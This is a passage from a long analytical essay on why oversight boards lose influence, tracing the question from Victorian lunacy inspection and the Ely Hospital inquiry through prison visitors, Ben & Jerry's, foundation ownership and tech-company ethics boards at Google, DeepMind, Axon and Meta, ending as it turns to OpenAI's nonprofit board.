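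This is strong evidence against total control, because a patient who refuses to work, and whom the staff then have to persuade, has some power. It is much weaker evidence against ordinary control. A patient at Lancaster could refuse to work in the laundry or smash a window, but he could not discharge himself, and Mullen herself says that the authorities strictly limited what patients could do.

### Boarding-out in Scotland

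Scotland had a different law and its own inspectors, and it kept many more patients out of institutions. Under a system called boarding-out, parishes paid for paupers to live in private houses. It began because there were too few asylum places when the Scottish Commissioners took office after an Act of 1857. Many insane people were living at home or in lodgings, often in poor conditions, and the Commissioners tried to improve those homes. *The State of Lunacy in Scotland* records that 1,847 of the 5,226 known pauper patients, or 35 per cent, lived in private houses on 1 January 1860.

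The Scottish inspectors had strong legal powers over these households. According to *New Scotch Lunacy Law*, a summary of the Act, they could order an inspection of any house that held a patient under a sheriff's order, and move the patient if the treatment was bad. By 1914 the parish's inspector of poor had to visit each pauper in a private house at least twice a year, and a Commissioner had to visit once. That was far more attention than the English Commissioners could give a patient in a county asylum.

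*Lunacy in Scotland* reports that in 1892 nearly a quarter of Scotland's registered patients lived in private dwellings, against about 7 per cent in England and Wales. The article estimates that the Scottish system could have taken some 15,000 people out of the "congested mammoth asylums" in England and Wales.

*The Progress of Mental Treatment in Scotland* (1914) reports that boarding a patient out cost about 8s. 6d. a week, including clothes and medical care, which was much cheaper than an asylum. Fewer than 4 per cent of these patients died each year. The Commissioners had recorded only two serious assaults in fifty-six years, and they said that the great majority of patients who had lived in both an asylum and a private house much preferred the private house.

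These results were probably worse than they look. Scottish asylums had a death rate of about 8 per cent around 1890, but the parishes would naturally have boarded out the quieter and healthier patients and left the sicker ones in the asylums. The Commissioners were also reporting on a system they had built. In 1855, before anyone supervised these homes properly, a Royal Commission found that some people in them died in conditions it called "inconceivably wretched".

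Boarding-out did not stop the growth in numbers either. *The Forty-First Annual Report of the Commissioners in Lunacy for Scotland* says that Scotland's registered insane rose from 5,824 to 15,399 in forty years, an increase of 164 per cent, while the population grew by 41 per cent. By 1914 just over 3,000 people lived in private houses and just over 16,000 in institutions, so the share boarded out had fallen to about 16 per cent. In England, 15,000 fewer asylum patients would have been a great relief in 1892, but the county and borough asylums were growing so fast that others would have filled the beds in less than ten years.

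Boarding-out did not make Scottish asylums gentler either. Halliday (2003) finds in *Themes in Scottish Asylum Culture* that most of them still managed patients through work and a system of rewards.

Scotland shows that keeping nearly everyone in an institution was partly a choice. In England, John Bucknill also tried boarding patients out in Devon, following a Belgian example, but frightened local residents opposed him. Some rural districts placed patients singly with nurses or keepers. The English Commissioners disapproved and preferred asylums because they could not inspect such homes, although Murphy notes that they had no direct evidence of poor care.

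### What declined, and what did not

The asylums undoubtedly grew. The Hampshire asylum held 0.56 patients for every thousand people in the county in 1854 and 1.76 in 1891. Burt shows that admissions rose only about as fast as the population, so most of the increase came from patients who stayed.

Loss of purpose is harder to show, because cure was never the asylums' only purpose. In 1857 the superintendent in Hampshire wrote that his asylum existed "to restore, relieve or protect" its patients. An asylum that looked after an incurable man for thirty years still served the last of these purposes if it looked after him well. Many new patients also continued to recover, at rates that changed little before 1900.

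Most residents lost individual attention. By 1900 hardly any county asylum was small enough for its superintendent to know the patients, as Tuke had wanted. Burt found case notes in Hampshire that repeat "no change" and "the same", followed in some cases by a recovery that seems to have been unexpected. In the twentieth century the asylums' purpose survived best outside the wards. *Outpatients clinics and the 1930 Mental Treatment Act* (Ellis and Brumby, 2026) describes how clinics for people living at home developed while the care of long-stay patients was underfunded.

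The evidence for an increase in coercion is weak. The Lancaster asylum had leg-irons in the 1830s, and the Leicestershire asylum let one patient in six go for walks alone in the 1860s. Later asylums had locked wards and sedative drugs, but the surviving records are too patchy to compare these with the older restraints. We can't show from this evidence that patients in 1910 lived under more force than patients in 1850, and they certainly lived under less than patients in 1820.

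"Decay" is a fair word for what happened to the long-stay patients, who filled most of the beds and steadily got less of what the founders had thought essential. It is misleading for the patients who went home after a few months. The asylums' published recovery rates mainly described these short-stay patients.

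## How can a board keep meeting after it has stopped mattering?

Much of the asylum overseers' work had become ceremonial oversight, in which the meetings, visits and reports continue but no longer change what the organisation does. Economists and sociologists have since proposed several explanations for this. Later cases, from a Cardiff hospital to an American ice cream company, show how accurate those explanations are.

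### How oversight becomes ceremony

Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of the body it oversees. The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gives the best-known account. An industry has a lot at stake in a few of its regulator's decisions, while each member of the public has little, so the industry works much harder to influence the regulator. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines. It had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938, which benefited existing airlines.

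An overseer can be captured without being bribed, because someone who has worked in an industry, or hopes to, may find its point of view reasonable. James Wilkes, the Commissioner who could not bring himself to ruin madhouse owners, had once run an asylum.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan showed that oversight can become ceremonial even if nobody has captured the overseers. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) they argued that organisations adopt the formal structures society expects, such as committees and written policies, because these bring legitimacy and money. The structures often fit the daily work badly, so managers keep the two apart. Meyer and Rowan were thinking particularly of American schools, where administrators kept careful track of who held a teaching certificate and which pupils belonged in which grade, but seldom watched anyone teach. A board in such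 an organisation can be sincere and busy without affecting the work.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). When what matters is hard to inspect, auditors check the organisation's own system for controlling it, and that system produces paperwork. A later English case fits his description. In February 2008, after examining the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust's finances and management, the regulator Monitor gave the trust more independence. Thirteen months later another regulator, the Healthcare Commission, reported serious failings in the trust's emergency care, some of them years old.

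In *Asylums*, which drew on a year of fieldwork at a large mental hospital in Washington, Erving Goffman described how institutions put on a show for outsiders. Guests tour the newest wards and meet the most cooperative inmates, and the room where families visit is better furnished than the rooms where patients live. The governors of Bethlem saw such a show when they walked round wards that the staff had prepared for them.

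More than one of these explanations can apply to the same board, but they call for different remedies. Surprise visits make it harder for managers to stage a show, but they do little good if the visitor already sees everything and sympathises with the managers. Replacing a sympathetic visitor with a stern one will not help if the new visitor reads only the paperwork.

### When does an institution keep a costly promise?

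The economist Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s suggests a simple condition. Suppose an institution gains g by breaking a promise, someone detects the breach with probability p, and the penalty is F. If the institution cares only about costs and benefits, it keeps the promise when

p × F > g.

If an institution gains 1,000 each time it breaks a promise and has a one in five chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 5,000 to outweigh the gains, because on average the institution can break the promise five times for each time it is caught.

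A board that can only report needs someone else to impose the penalty. If q is the chance that anyone acts on a report, the condition becomes p × q × F > g. With the same numbers and q equal to one half, the penalty must exceed 10,000. If q is zero, no penalty is large enough, however good the inspectors are. The Commissioners in Lunacy easily detected the missing night watch in Worcestershire, but they could not penalise anyone for it.

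The gain from breaking the promise can also grow after the founders have designed the oversight. If it rises from 1,000 to 10,000, a penalty that was more than enough before becomes far too small, even though nobody has weakened the board.

The condition applies only to institutions that weigh the consequences of keeping or breaking a promise. Some people keep difficult promises because they believe in them, as John Conolly did at Hanwell. Others break promises without noticing, and a larger penalty does little to stop them.

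### Ely Hospital

In July 1967 the *News of the World*, a Sunday newspaper, sent the Minister of Health a statement from a nursing assistant at Ely Hospital in Cardiff. Ely was a long-stay hospital, mainly for people with learning disabilities. The nursing assistant, whom the Ely Hospital Committee of Inquiry called XY, alleged that staff on the male wards had treated patients cruelly and stolen their food. According to Hansard (1969), the Welsh Hospital Board set up an inquiry at the minister's request, led by the barrister Geoffrey Howe.

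The inquiry found that XY had described events largely accurately but had often misjudged the reasons for them. In its conclusions (*Chapter 13 of Report on Ely Hospital*), it attributed most of the ill-treatment to rough, old-fashioned nursing by untrained staff. Staff slapped an epileptic patient's face to control him. A charge nurse stitched a patient's scalp wound and sedated him, and no doctor saw the man until the next day. Heavier penalties alone would probably not have prevented this, because the nurses thought it was normal.

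Ely's board, the Hospital Management Committee, had a legal duty to "control and manage" the hospital. *The Hospital Management Committee*, a chapter of the inquiry's report, describes how the board worked. The same members sat on every sub-committee, and all the sub-committees met on one morning a month. The sub-committee for gardens and engineering typically started ten minutes after the one for the wards. The members usually finished everything in about two hours, and for three years they held no regular meeting at Ely.

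Members did visit Ely Hospital, and some of what they wrote was accurate. In October 1965 they wrote in the visitors' book that staffing was getting worse and needed urgent attention. They asked for a review of nurse numbers and suggested a training school. By the time of the inquiry, nobody had reviewed the numbers on the male side, and Ely still had no training for its nurses. The chairman did not know whether the hospital employed an occupational therapist. A senior member made a long inspection the day before he gave evidence, and said he had always been "perfectly" happy with what he saw.

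Two important Ministry of Health circulars on improving hospitals like Ely also never went before the committee, though both required it to act. The Ministry used pink paper for circulars that members had to consider themselves, but it had printed these two on ordinary paper.

The committee tried harder over crowding. It asked for three new fifty-bed units in 1963 and complained repeatedly when nothing happened. The authorities eventually approved three thirty-bed wards but wanted all ninety beds for additional patients, which would have left the existing wards as full as before. The inquiry thought the committee scarcely deserved criticism for this. The regional hospital board, which stood above the committee, had powers to raise standards at Ely but had not used them. It did not accept that inspecting Ely was its job, and nobody else inspected the hospital effectively.

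The staff knew far more than the committee, but speaking up was dangerous. A competent nurse who reported a colleague for ill-treating a patient in 1964 had his duties changed until he had little choice but to resign. After another nurse saw the same colleague attack patients, the colleague made an unfounded charge against him. One of the committee's own sub-committees accepted the charge, and he lost his job in January 1968. In terms of the deterrence condition, the penalty fell on the people who made detection possible.

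Meyer and Rowan's account fits Ely best. The committee kept meeting and visiting, but this had little connection with the nursing. Capture in Stigler's sense explains less, because nothing in the inquiry suggests that committee members gained from the neglect. The staff also did not need to stage much of a show, since the visitors could see the crowding and the shortage of nurses, and sometimes recorded them.

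The scandal brought a faster response than entries in the visitors' book had. By mid-April 1969, three weeks after the report came out, ministers had begun or completed action on 38 of its 45 recommendations, according to Hansard. They were still discussing hospital inspection, and later that year they set up the Hospital Advisory Service to visit long-stay hospitals.

### Prison visitors

The Home Secretary appointed unpaid local people to Boards of Visitors for prisons in England and Wales. Members could enter at any time and speak to any prisoner out of the officers' hearing, which gave them better access than many asylum visitors had. But they reported to the Home Secretary, who also ran the prisons.

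The boards also heard the more serious disciplinary charges and could take away remission, the time off a sentence for good behaviour, which made prisoners wary of them. After a riot at Hull prison in 1976, its board punished many of those involved. The courts later quashed some of the board's decisions because the hearings had been unfair. A prisoner who wanted to complain about an officer had to take the complaint to people who could keep him in prison longer. Lord Woolf's report on the 1990 riot at Strangeways prison recommended ending this double role, and the boards lost their disciplinary powers in 1992. In 2003 they became Independent Monitoring Boards.

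The reform made the boards more independent of prison discipline, but they still cannot order a governor to do anything, and ministers still appoint them. The boards also monitor immigration removal centres. In 2017 an officer at one centre, Brook House near Gatwick, secretly filmed colleagues abusing detainees, and the BBC broadcast the film. In 2023 a public inquiry reported credible evidence of nineteen incidents, in about five months, that could have amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment. Brook House had its own monitoring board, whose members visited regularly, but, as at Ely, a member of staff and a journalist exposed the abuse.

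Prison boards can miss abuse partly because officers do not abuse people in front of visitors. The boards may be better at spotting lasting problems, such as dirty cells and broken showers, but they depend on a minister to act. Since 2017 the Chief Inspector of Prisons, who is separate from the boards, has been able to send the Justice Secretary an urgent notification about a failing prison, and the minister has promised to reply publicly within 28 days. This makes the report more awkward to ignore, though it doesn't guarantee that the prison will improve.

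### Ben & Jerry's

The independent board of Ben & Jerry's has clearly been active. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) covers its history. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of eleven. Nine were independent directors who chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity, and it could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that damaged the brand. Unilever controlled the money and operations and appointed the chief executive.

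The arrangement lasted two decades without an open break. The board says that in 2008 it objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept the factory open. If this is accurate, the board made the parent company give up a saving.

The break came in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The board had decided that the company should stop selling ice cream in the territories Israel has occupied since 1967. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under another arrangement. The chief executive controlled the website, so the board had to send its own statement to a television network. Several American states sold their Unilever shares. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, but Unilever had also just published disappointing results, so the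 announcement cannot account for the whole fall.

In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the rights to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. That is mostly fair, but the licensee did not get the English trademarks. In a later settlement the board also got Unilever to promise to buy from a Palestinian almond collective, although the two sides were soon in court over whether Unilever had kept that promise.

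Unilever separated its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, into a new company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned instead of signing Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board. Magnum reportedly planned to choose a new chair who would fill the independent seats. Early in 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

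None of the four explanations fits this case well. The board acted on what it believed and was neither captured nor deceived. It lost because the owner employed the staff, could sell the Israeli business and, unless the courts decide otherwise, could change the rules on who sat on the board. If the seats are filled again with people the owner finds agreeable, the board could resume regular meetings but matter much less.

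### Companies that foundations own

The longest-lasting owners with a stated purpose are the industrial foundations of northern Europe. An industrial foundation is a non-profit body that owns a company, usually with the main goal of preserving it. Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk in Denmark and Bosch in Germany all have owners of this kind.

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with about 50,000 others, using data from 2003 to 2012. It estimated that 30 per cent of the foundation-owned firms survived beyond the age of forty, against 10 per cent of the others.

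That comparison is biased in favour of the foundations. Founders usually hand over a company after it has succeeded, often about thirty years after starting it, so many firms fail before a foundation could own them. Suppose 100 identical firms start up, 40 close within thirty years, and the owners of 10 of the survivors then give them to foundations. All 10 foundation-owned firms have survived thirty years, compared with 50 of the other 90, or 56 per cent, even though the foundations have not yet done anything.

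Thomsen and colleagues therefore also compared only firms that had reached the age of thirty. By sixty, 30 per cent of the foundations' firms had gone, against 80 per cent of the others. That is a loss of about 1.2 per cent of firms a year, compared with 5.2 per cent, and the head start cannot explain the gap.

Other kinds of selection could still explain part of why foundation-owned firms close less often. Founders who choose a foundation may already have been running unusually cautious companies. The found ation-owned firms were also much larger, averaging 817 employees against 38, and large firms close less often. After allowing for size and profits, the researchers still found fewer closures among foundation-owned firms than among firms in general, but no clear difference from family firms. The advantage may come from an owner who does not want to sell, whether or not that owner has a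 charter. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of the international evidence, is also favourable to foundation ownership, but warns that foundations need good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

Survival is also a poor measure of whether an institution has kept its purpose. The county asylums lasted well over a century. An industrial foundation has an easier task than most boards because its main promise is to keep the company going, and profits help it do that. Fried and Reiter make the same point about the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company. Its trustees must keep money flowing to a school, so they want much the same thing as the other shareholders. Novo Nordisk's foundation needs the company's dividends to pay for medical research. In terms of the deterrence condition, these owners rarely gain much by breaking their promise. They are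 good evidence that a purpose-bound owner can last, but weak evidence that one can make a company give up large profits.

### Should investors be able to remove a guardian?

Fried and Reiter use the term "guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. The usual worry is that guardians give way to money, which *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, calls "drift". Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much. A mission such as benefiting humanity has no agreed measure, so nobody can pay guardians by results, and nobody can dismiss them if they do badly.

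They know of only three companies where guardians have had a mission so sharply at odds with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count the first two as failures, OpenAI because its board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back within days. They conclude that investors need a "kill switch" like the one Anthropic's investors have, which lets a large majority remove the guardians. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried told Gioino (2026) that guardians would restrain themselves "because they don't want to be thrown out".

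The reply is that this defeats the purpose of having guardians. That objection predates Fried and Reiter's paper. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch complained that Anthropic had not shown publicly that its trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

Suppose the guardians block a project worth 1,000 to investors, and removing them would cost investors 300 in legal fees, bad publicity and the effort of assembling a large majority. The investors would gain 700 by removing the guardians. Guardians who want to keep their posts will therefore block only projects worth less than 300. They can't enforce promises that would cost investors more than that, which are presumably the ones the founders created them to enforce.

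Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. They answer that if humanity were really in danger, investors would probably not use it, or would fear how the public and the government would react. In the example, the cost of removal would then be far more than 300. That is plausible in an obvious emergency. But a dispute over a dangerous product is more likely to be about a risk that nobody can measure, and the investors, who would be losing money, would decide whether the guardians were being unreasonable.

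Two failures are also thin evidence for a general rule, particularly as the boards lost both fights. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI could equally be examples of guardians with too little power to carry out their decisions. Fried and Reiter's claim that someone should be able to remove a reckless guardian is stronger, but that power need not belong to an investor. A court or a public regulator could remove guardians for stated reasons such as misconduct, and fixed terms would limit the damage one person could do. In Denmark a public authority supervises the industrial foundations, so their boards answer to a body with no stake in the profits.

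### Six tests of a working board

These cases suggest six things to check. A board with information and resources is more likely to detect a broken promise. Detection is more likely to have consequences if the board has its own powers and an audience for its reports. Independent appointment and a secure charter help keep the board willing and able to act. A board that has all six can still make bad decisions.

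1. **Information.** Members should be able to go where they like, see the original records and talk privately to staff and to the people affected. They also need to protect anyone who tells them something. A useful question is what the board has learned in the past year that the managers had not already told it.

2. **Power.** The board should be able to stop or change something on its own authority, and there should be a recent occasion when it did. The regional board above Ely had powers that it never used, which did the patients no more good than having none. Ben & Jerry's directors could object to a decision but did not control the people who carried it out.

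3. **Independent appointment.** The managers and anyone who profits from a broken promise should not choose the members, set their pay or decide whether they stay. Letting members choose their own successors solves this problem but creates the one that worries Fried, so someone without a financial interest needs a way to remove them for misconduct.

4. **Resources.** Members need enough time, expert staff and money for the size of the organisation, and these have to grow as it grows. Ely's committee had two hours a month for several hospitals. The number of Commissioners in Lunacy did not keep pace with the number of patients.

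5. **A charter that is hard to amend.** The body under oversight should not be able to change the board's purpose, powers or membership rules by itself. The smaller documents need checking as well as the main one, since Magnum used a change to the bylaws to remove the chair of Ben & Jerry's.

6. **An audience able to act.** The board's reports should go to someone who can impose a cost on the organisation, and preferably someone who has to answer in public by a fixed date. Ely's visitors wrote their warnings in a book that went back to their own committee. XY wrote to a newspaper, and the minister had an inquiry set up.

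## What became of the first ethics boards at technology companies?

Technology companies set up outside ethics boards years before OpenAI and Anthropic took their present form. Four of these boards are well documented, and none would have passed all six tests of a working board. Google cancelled its council after nine days. DeepMind's panel of health reviewers ended when their unit moved to Google. Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned together. Meta's Oversight Board still operates, but Meta has recently made some of its biggest policy changes without it.

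### Google's external council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) presented it as an addition to the company's internal procedures for applying its AI Principles, an ethical code from June 2018. Google chose the eight members, who included technologists and specialists in digital ethics. The council could only give advice. Its recommendations were meant for Google and others working on technologies such as facial recognition, according to *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (Reuters, 2019).

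The conflict was over who sat on Google's council. One member, Kay Coles James, ran the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* describes an open letter in which thousands of Google employees asked the company to remove her, accusing her of hostility to transgender people, gay people and immigrants. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On 4 April Google ended the council in a note at the top of the blog post that had announced it. The council never met, although Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reports that it was supposed to meet four times that year.

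Nobody can know whether the council would have given good advice. Google had committed to so little that it could drop the council with a few sentences on a blog. Google's employees had no formal role, but they affected the outcome far more than the council's members did.

### DeepMind's ethics board and health reviewers

When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee DeepMind's technology. Neither company published a list of members, and outsiders could not tell how often the board met or whether it decided anything.

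DeepMind Health's reviewers worked much more openly. DeepMind launched the unit in February 2016 to work with National Health Service hospitals, and announced an independent review panel at the same time. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) recalled the founding belief that "pioneering technology should be matched with pioneering oversight".

DeepMind itself chose the nine members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017). The company had wanted experts "who could be angry and critical", according to *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017). The members included Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, and Julian Huppert, a former MP who chaired the panel. They could not stop a project, but they had unusually good access. A statistician quoted by the Science Media Centre praised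 the panel for having its own budget and no non-disclosure agreements.

The panel's first report came out in July 2017, two days after the privacy regulator found that the handling of 1.6 million patients' records in DeepMind's work with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had been unlawful. The reviewers could hardly have prevented the original arrangement, because the Royal Free had started working with DeepMind in July 2015, before the panel existed. Quartz reported that, even with special access to DeepMind's systems and staff, the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how the company used AI on health data.

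In 2018 the panel asked how DeepMind planned to make a profit, how it related to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and whether it might come to dominate its market (Lovett, *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat*). That November, DeepMind announced that the team behind its main hospital app would join Google. A spokesperson said that the panel was unlikely to be the right structure for a global operation, and the 2018 report was its last.

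The reviewers had been right to ask about the unit's relationship with Alphabet. Their panel had been set up to review only that unit, so its work ended when Alphabet reorganised the unit. Alphabet never had to overrule the reviewers or dismiss them in a public dispute.

### Axon's AI ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. It recruited experts in technology, policing and privacy, with the law professor Barry Friedman as chair. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members say they joined because they thought they could steer Axon away from harmful uses of police technology. The board was "advisory only", though Axon had promised to consult it.

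For a time Axon often took its ethics board's advice. It kept facial recognition out of its products, withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media sites, and supported laws to control licence-plate readers. The board's members also valued seeing what Axon might make next, because they could warn the public and legislators about it.

In the spring of 2022, Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser. Police would have used the drone only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

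On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan. It wanted to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras streaming live video. The board had warned against constant live surveillance for years. Its members had pleaded with Axon to hold back the announcement, but Axon went ahead without the consultation it had promised.

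Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022, and the company halted its Taser drone project as they left. According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), the chief executive, Rick Smith, had said the week before that he was going ahead with it. In Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Friedman says that Axon was "jumping over the head of the board", while Smith regrets that the members left before Axon could answer their technical questions.

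Resigning together was probably the strongest thing Axon's board could do. Axon benefited from the members' reputations, and by leaving they withdrew that benefit and publicly explained why. But a board can do this only once, and the members who left also gave up their early view of Axon's plans, which had been one of their main reasons for staying.

The effect of the resignations alone is hard to judge, because many other people were also criticising the drone. Friedman also thought that Axon was at least a couple of years from having anything to sell, so the pause did it little harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2022), a digital rights group whose lawyer Jennifer Lynch was among those who resigned, described the plan as thwarted "for now".

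Axon later formed a new advisory council. Reilly reports in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that the company also bought a maker of military drones. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare people's faces with a watch list. Axon had agreed in 2019 to keep facial recognition off its cameras, so the old board's success on this issue lasted about six years.

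### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, when the company was under attack over hate speech, disinformation and privacy. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wanted a kind of "supreme court" for difficult decisions about what people could post. According to AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019), he promised that the board's rulings would bind the company even when he disagreed with them.

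Facebook chose the first co-chairs of the Oversight Board, who then helped it choose the other members. The board now has 21 members from many countries, who serve fixed terms. It can order Meta to restore or remove an individual post. It also recommends changes to Meta's general rules, and Meta must respond within 60 days but can reject them. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's review of its first five years, explains that an irrevocable trust pays for its work and that Meta cannot take back money it has already committed.

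These protections are much stronger than anything Google, DeepMind or Axon offered, but the board's binding decisions cover very few cases. The board published just over 200 decisions in its first five years. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than seven million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hateful conduct rule. The board therefore depends on its recommendations to affect most users.

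#### How often does Meta follow the recommendations?

The Oversight Board says that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of its more than 300 recommendations, but this figure is probably too high. The board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gave 74 per cent of 317, which included recommendations still in progress and others that Meta said it was already following.

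By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). For the second half of that year, it listed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term work and 2 as needing no further updates. These figures cover only the recommendations Meta was still tracking, so they cannot be used to calculate an overall completion rate.

Even a recommendation that counts as implemented may not have achieved much. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta to create a framework for judging its own work during elections and to publish the results. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had done so. Sixteen months later the board's co-chairs complained that Meta still had no public measure of how well its election enforcement worked.

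Some of the changes were substantial. The board persuaded Meta to allow an Iranian protest slogan that moderators had treated as a death threat, and Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29 per cent across the accounts the board checked. The board also investigated cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users extra reviews before Meta removed their posts. Harmful posts could stay up for days or longer while they awaited review. After the board made 32 recommendations, Meta reported that it had cut the time it took to resolve most of these reviews by 96 per cent.

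But a whistleblower, not the board, revealed cross-check to the public. The board relies on Meta to answer its questions, and admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, still credits the board with real independence from Meta and with exposing processes that outsiders could not otherwise see.

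#### The January 2025 changes

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hate speech. It had not asked its Oversight Board about the new hate speech rules. "We did not know that they were going to be revising that standard," the co-chair Michael McConnell said, according to Fortune (2025). In its first public statement on the changes, the board welcomed Meta's plan to revise its approach to fact-checking.

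The board was more critical in April, when it ruled on eleven cases. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* says that Meta made the changes hastily and departed from its usual procedure. The board issued 17 recommendations, including one that Meta assess how the new rules affected human rights. In two cases about transgender people, it also asked Meta to stop using the word "transgenderism" in its rules. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reports that Meta said it was still "assessing feasibility" and would not commit to the three other recommendations in those cases.

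A majority of the board had agreed with Meta that the two posts in those cases should stay up. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the board was itself becoming more tolerant of harmful speech. That could be a sign of capture, but a handful of rulings is not much evidence. The board said the January changes had not affected the outcomes, and in the same batch of rulings it ordered Meta to take down five posts, three of them about riots in Britain.

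The board also said little about other scandals that year. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* notes that the board was silent after reports that Meta's rules had let chatbots engage in "sensual" role-play with children. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair, told Platformer that the comparison with a court had made the board reluctant to comment on anything outside its cases. "I think that has constrained us," he said.

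#### The board in 2026

In 2026, the board began reviewing Meta's decisions to disable whole accounts, and in June it said that one ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). It also continued to overrule Meta on single posts. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* orders the removal of a deepfake that Meta had left up.

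The Oversight Board had more trouble with policy. Earlier in the year it had advised Meta on where it would be safe to introduce community notes, which let users add context to one another's posts. In September Meta announced tests in sixteen Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) thanked Meta for testing before a wider launch, but said it had not received the first report it had requested on how Meta would judge the risks in each country. It also urged Meta not to treat the notes as a replacement for fact-checking.

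In October the Oversight Board's co-chairs criticised Meta for removing an account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections. They also objected to restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The Oversight Board (2026) said it remained "unclear" why Meta's election safeguards had not corrected the mistaken removal of the No Kings account sooner. The board was commenting outside its formal cases, as Carozza had wanted, but it was still asking Meta for basic explanations.

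### Abolition and slow decline

A board that slowly loses influence is harder to spot than one that is abolished, as Google's council was, because it still publishes rulings and the company still replies to them. Axon and Meta both consulted their boards on narrow questions but bypassed them on a much larger one. Axon's members voted on a small drone trial but could not stop the announcement about schools. Meta's board had no say in the new rules for posts about transgender people, though it could rule on single posts.

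A useful test of an ethics board would be to list the company's most important decisions each year and check which ones the board heard about in time to object. Counting rulings or accepted recommendations would miss this.

Meta's board may have declined less than it seems, because Meta always kept the right to rewrite its rules, but Meta's reasons for listening to the board have changed. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the board's creation, told Platformer that in 2020 Zuckerberg thought the board was both the right thing to do and in his interest. Technology companies had more to fear from American regulators at the time. Klonick gives the board a C but would still have created it.

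She also thinks that funding the board a few years at a time makes members less willing to push back against Meta. The trust protects the money Meta has already paid in, which covers the board's work up to 2027, but Meta has no obligation to add more after that.

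## Has OpenAI's nonprofit board kept its power over the company?

OpenAI's nonprofit board has much stronger legal powers than the boards at Google, DeepMind, Axon or Meta ever had. It appoints every director of the company that makes ChatGPT, and one of its committees can stop the release of a model. But the one time the board used its full authority, firing the chief executive in November 2023, it had to reinstate him within days. Since then, two state attorneys general have put the board's powers into written agreements. Most of the board's members now also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

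### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

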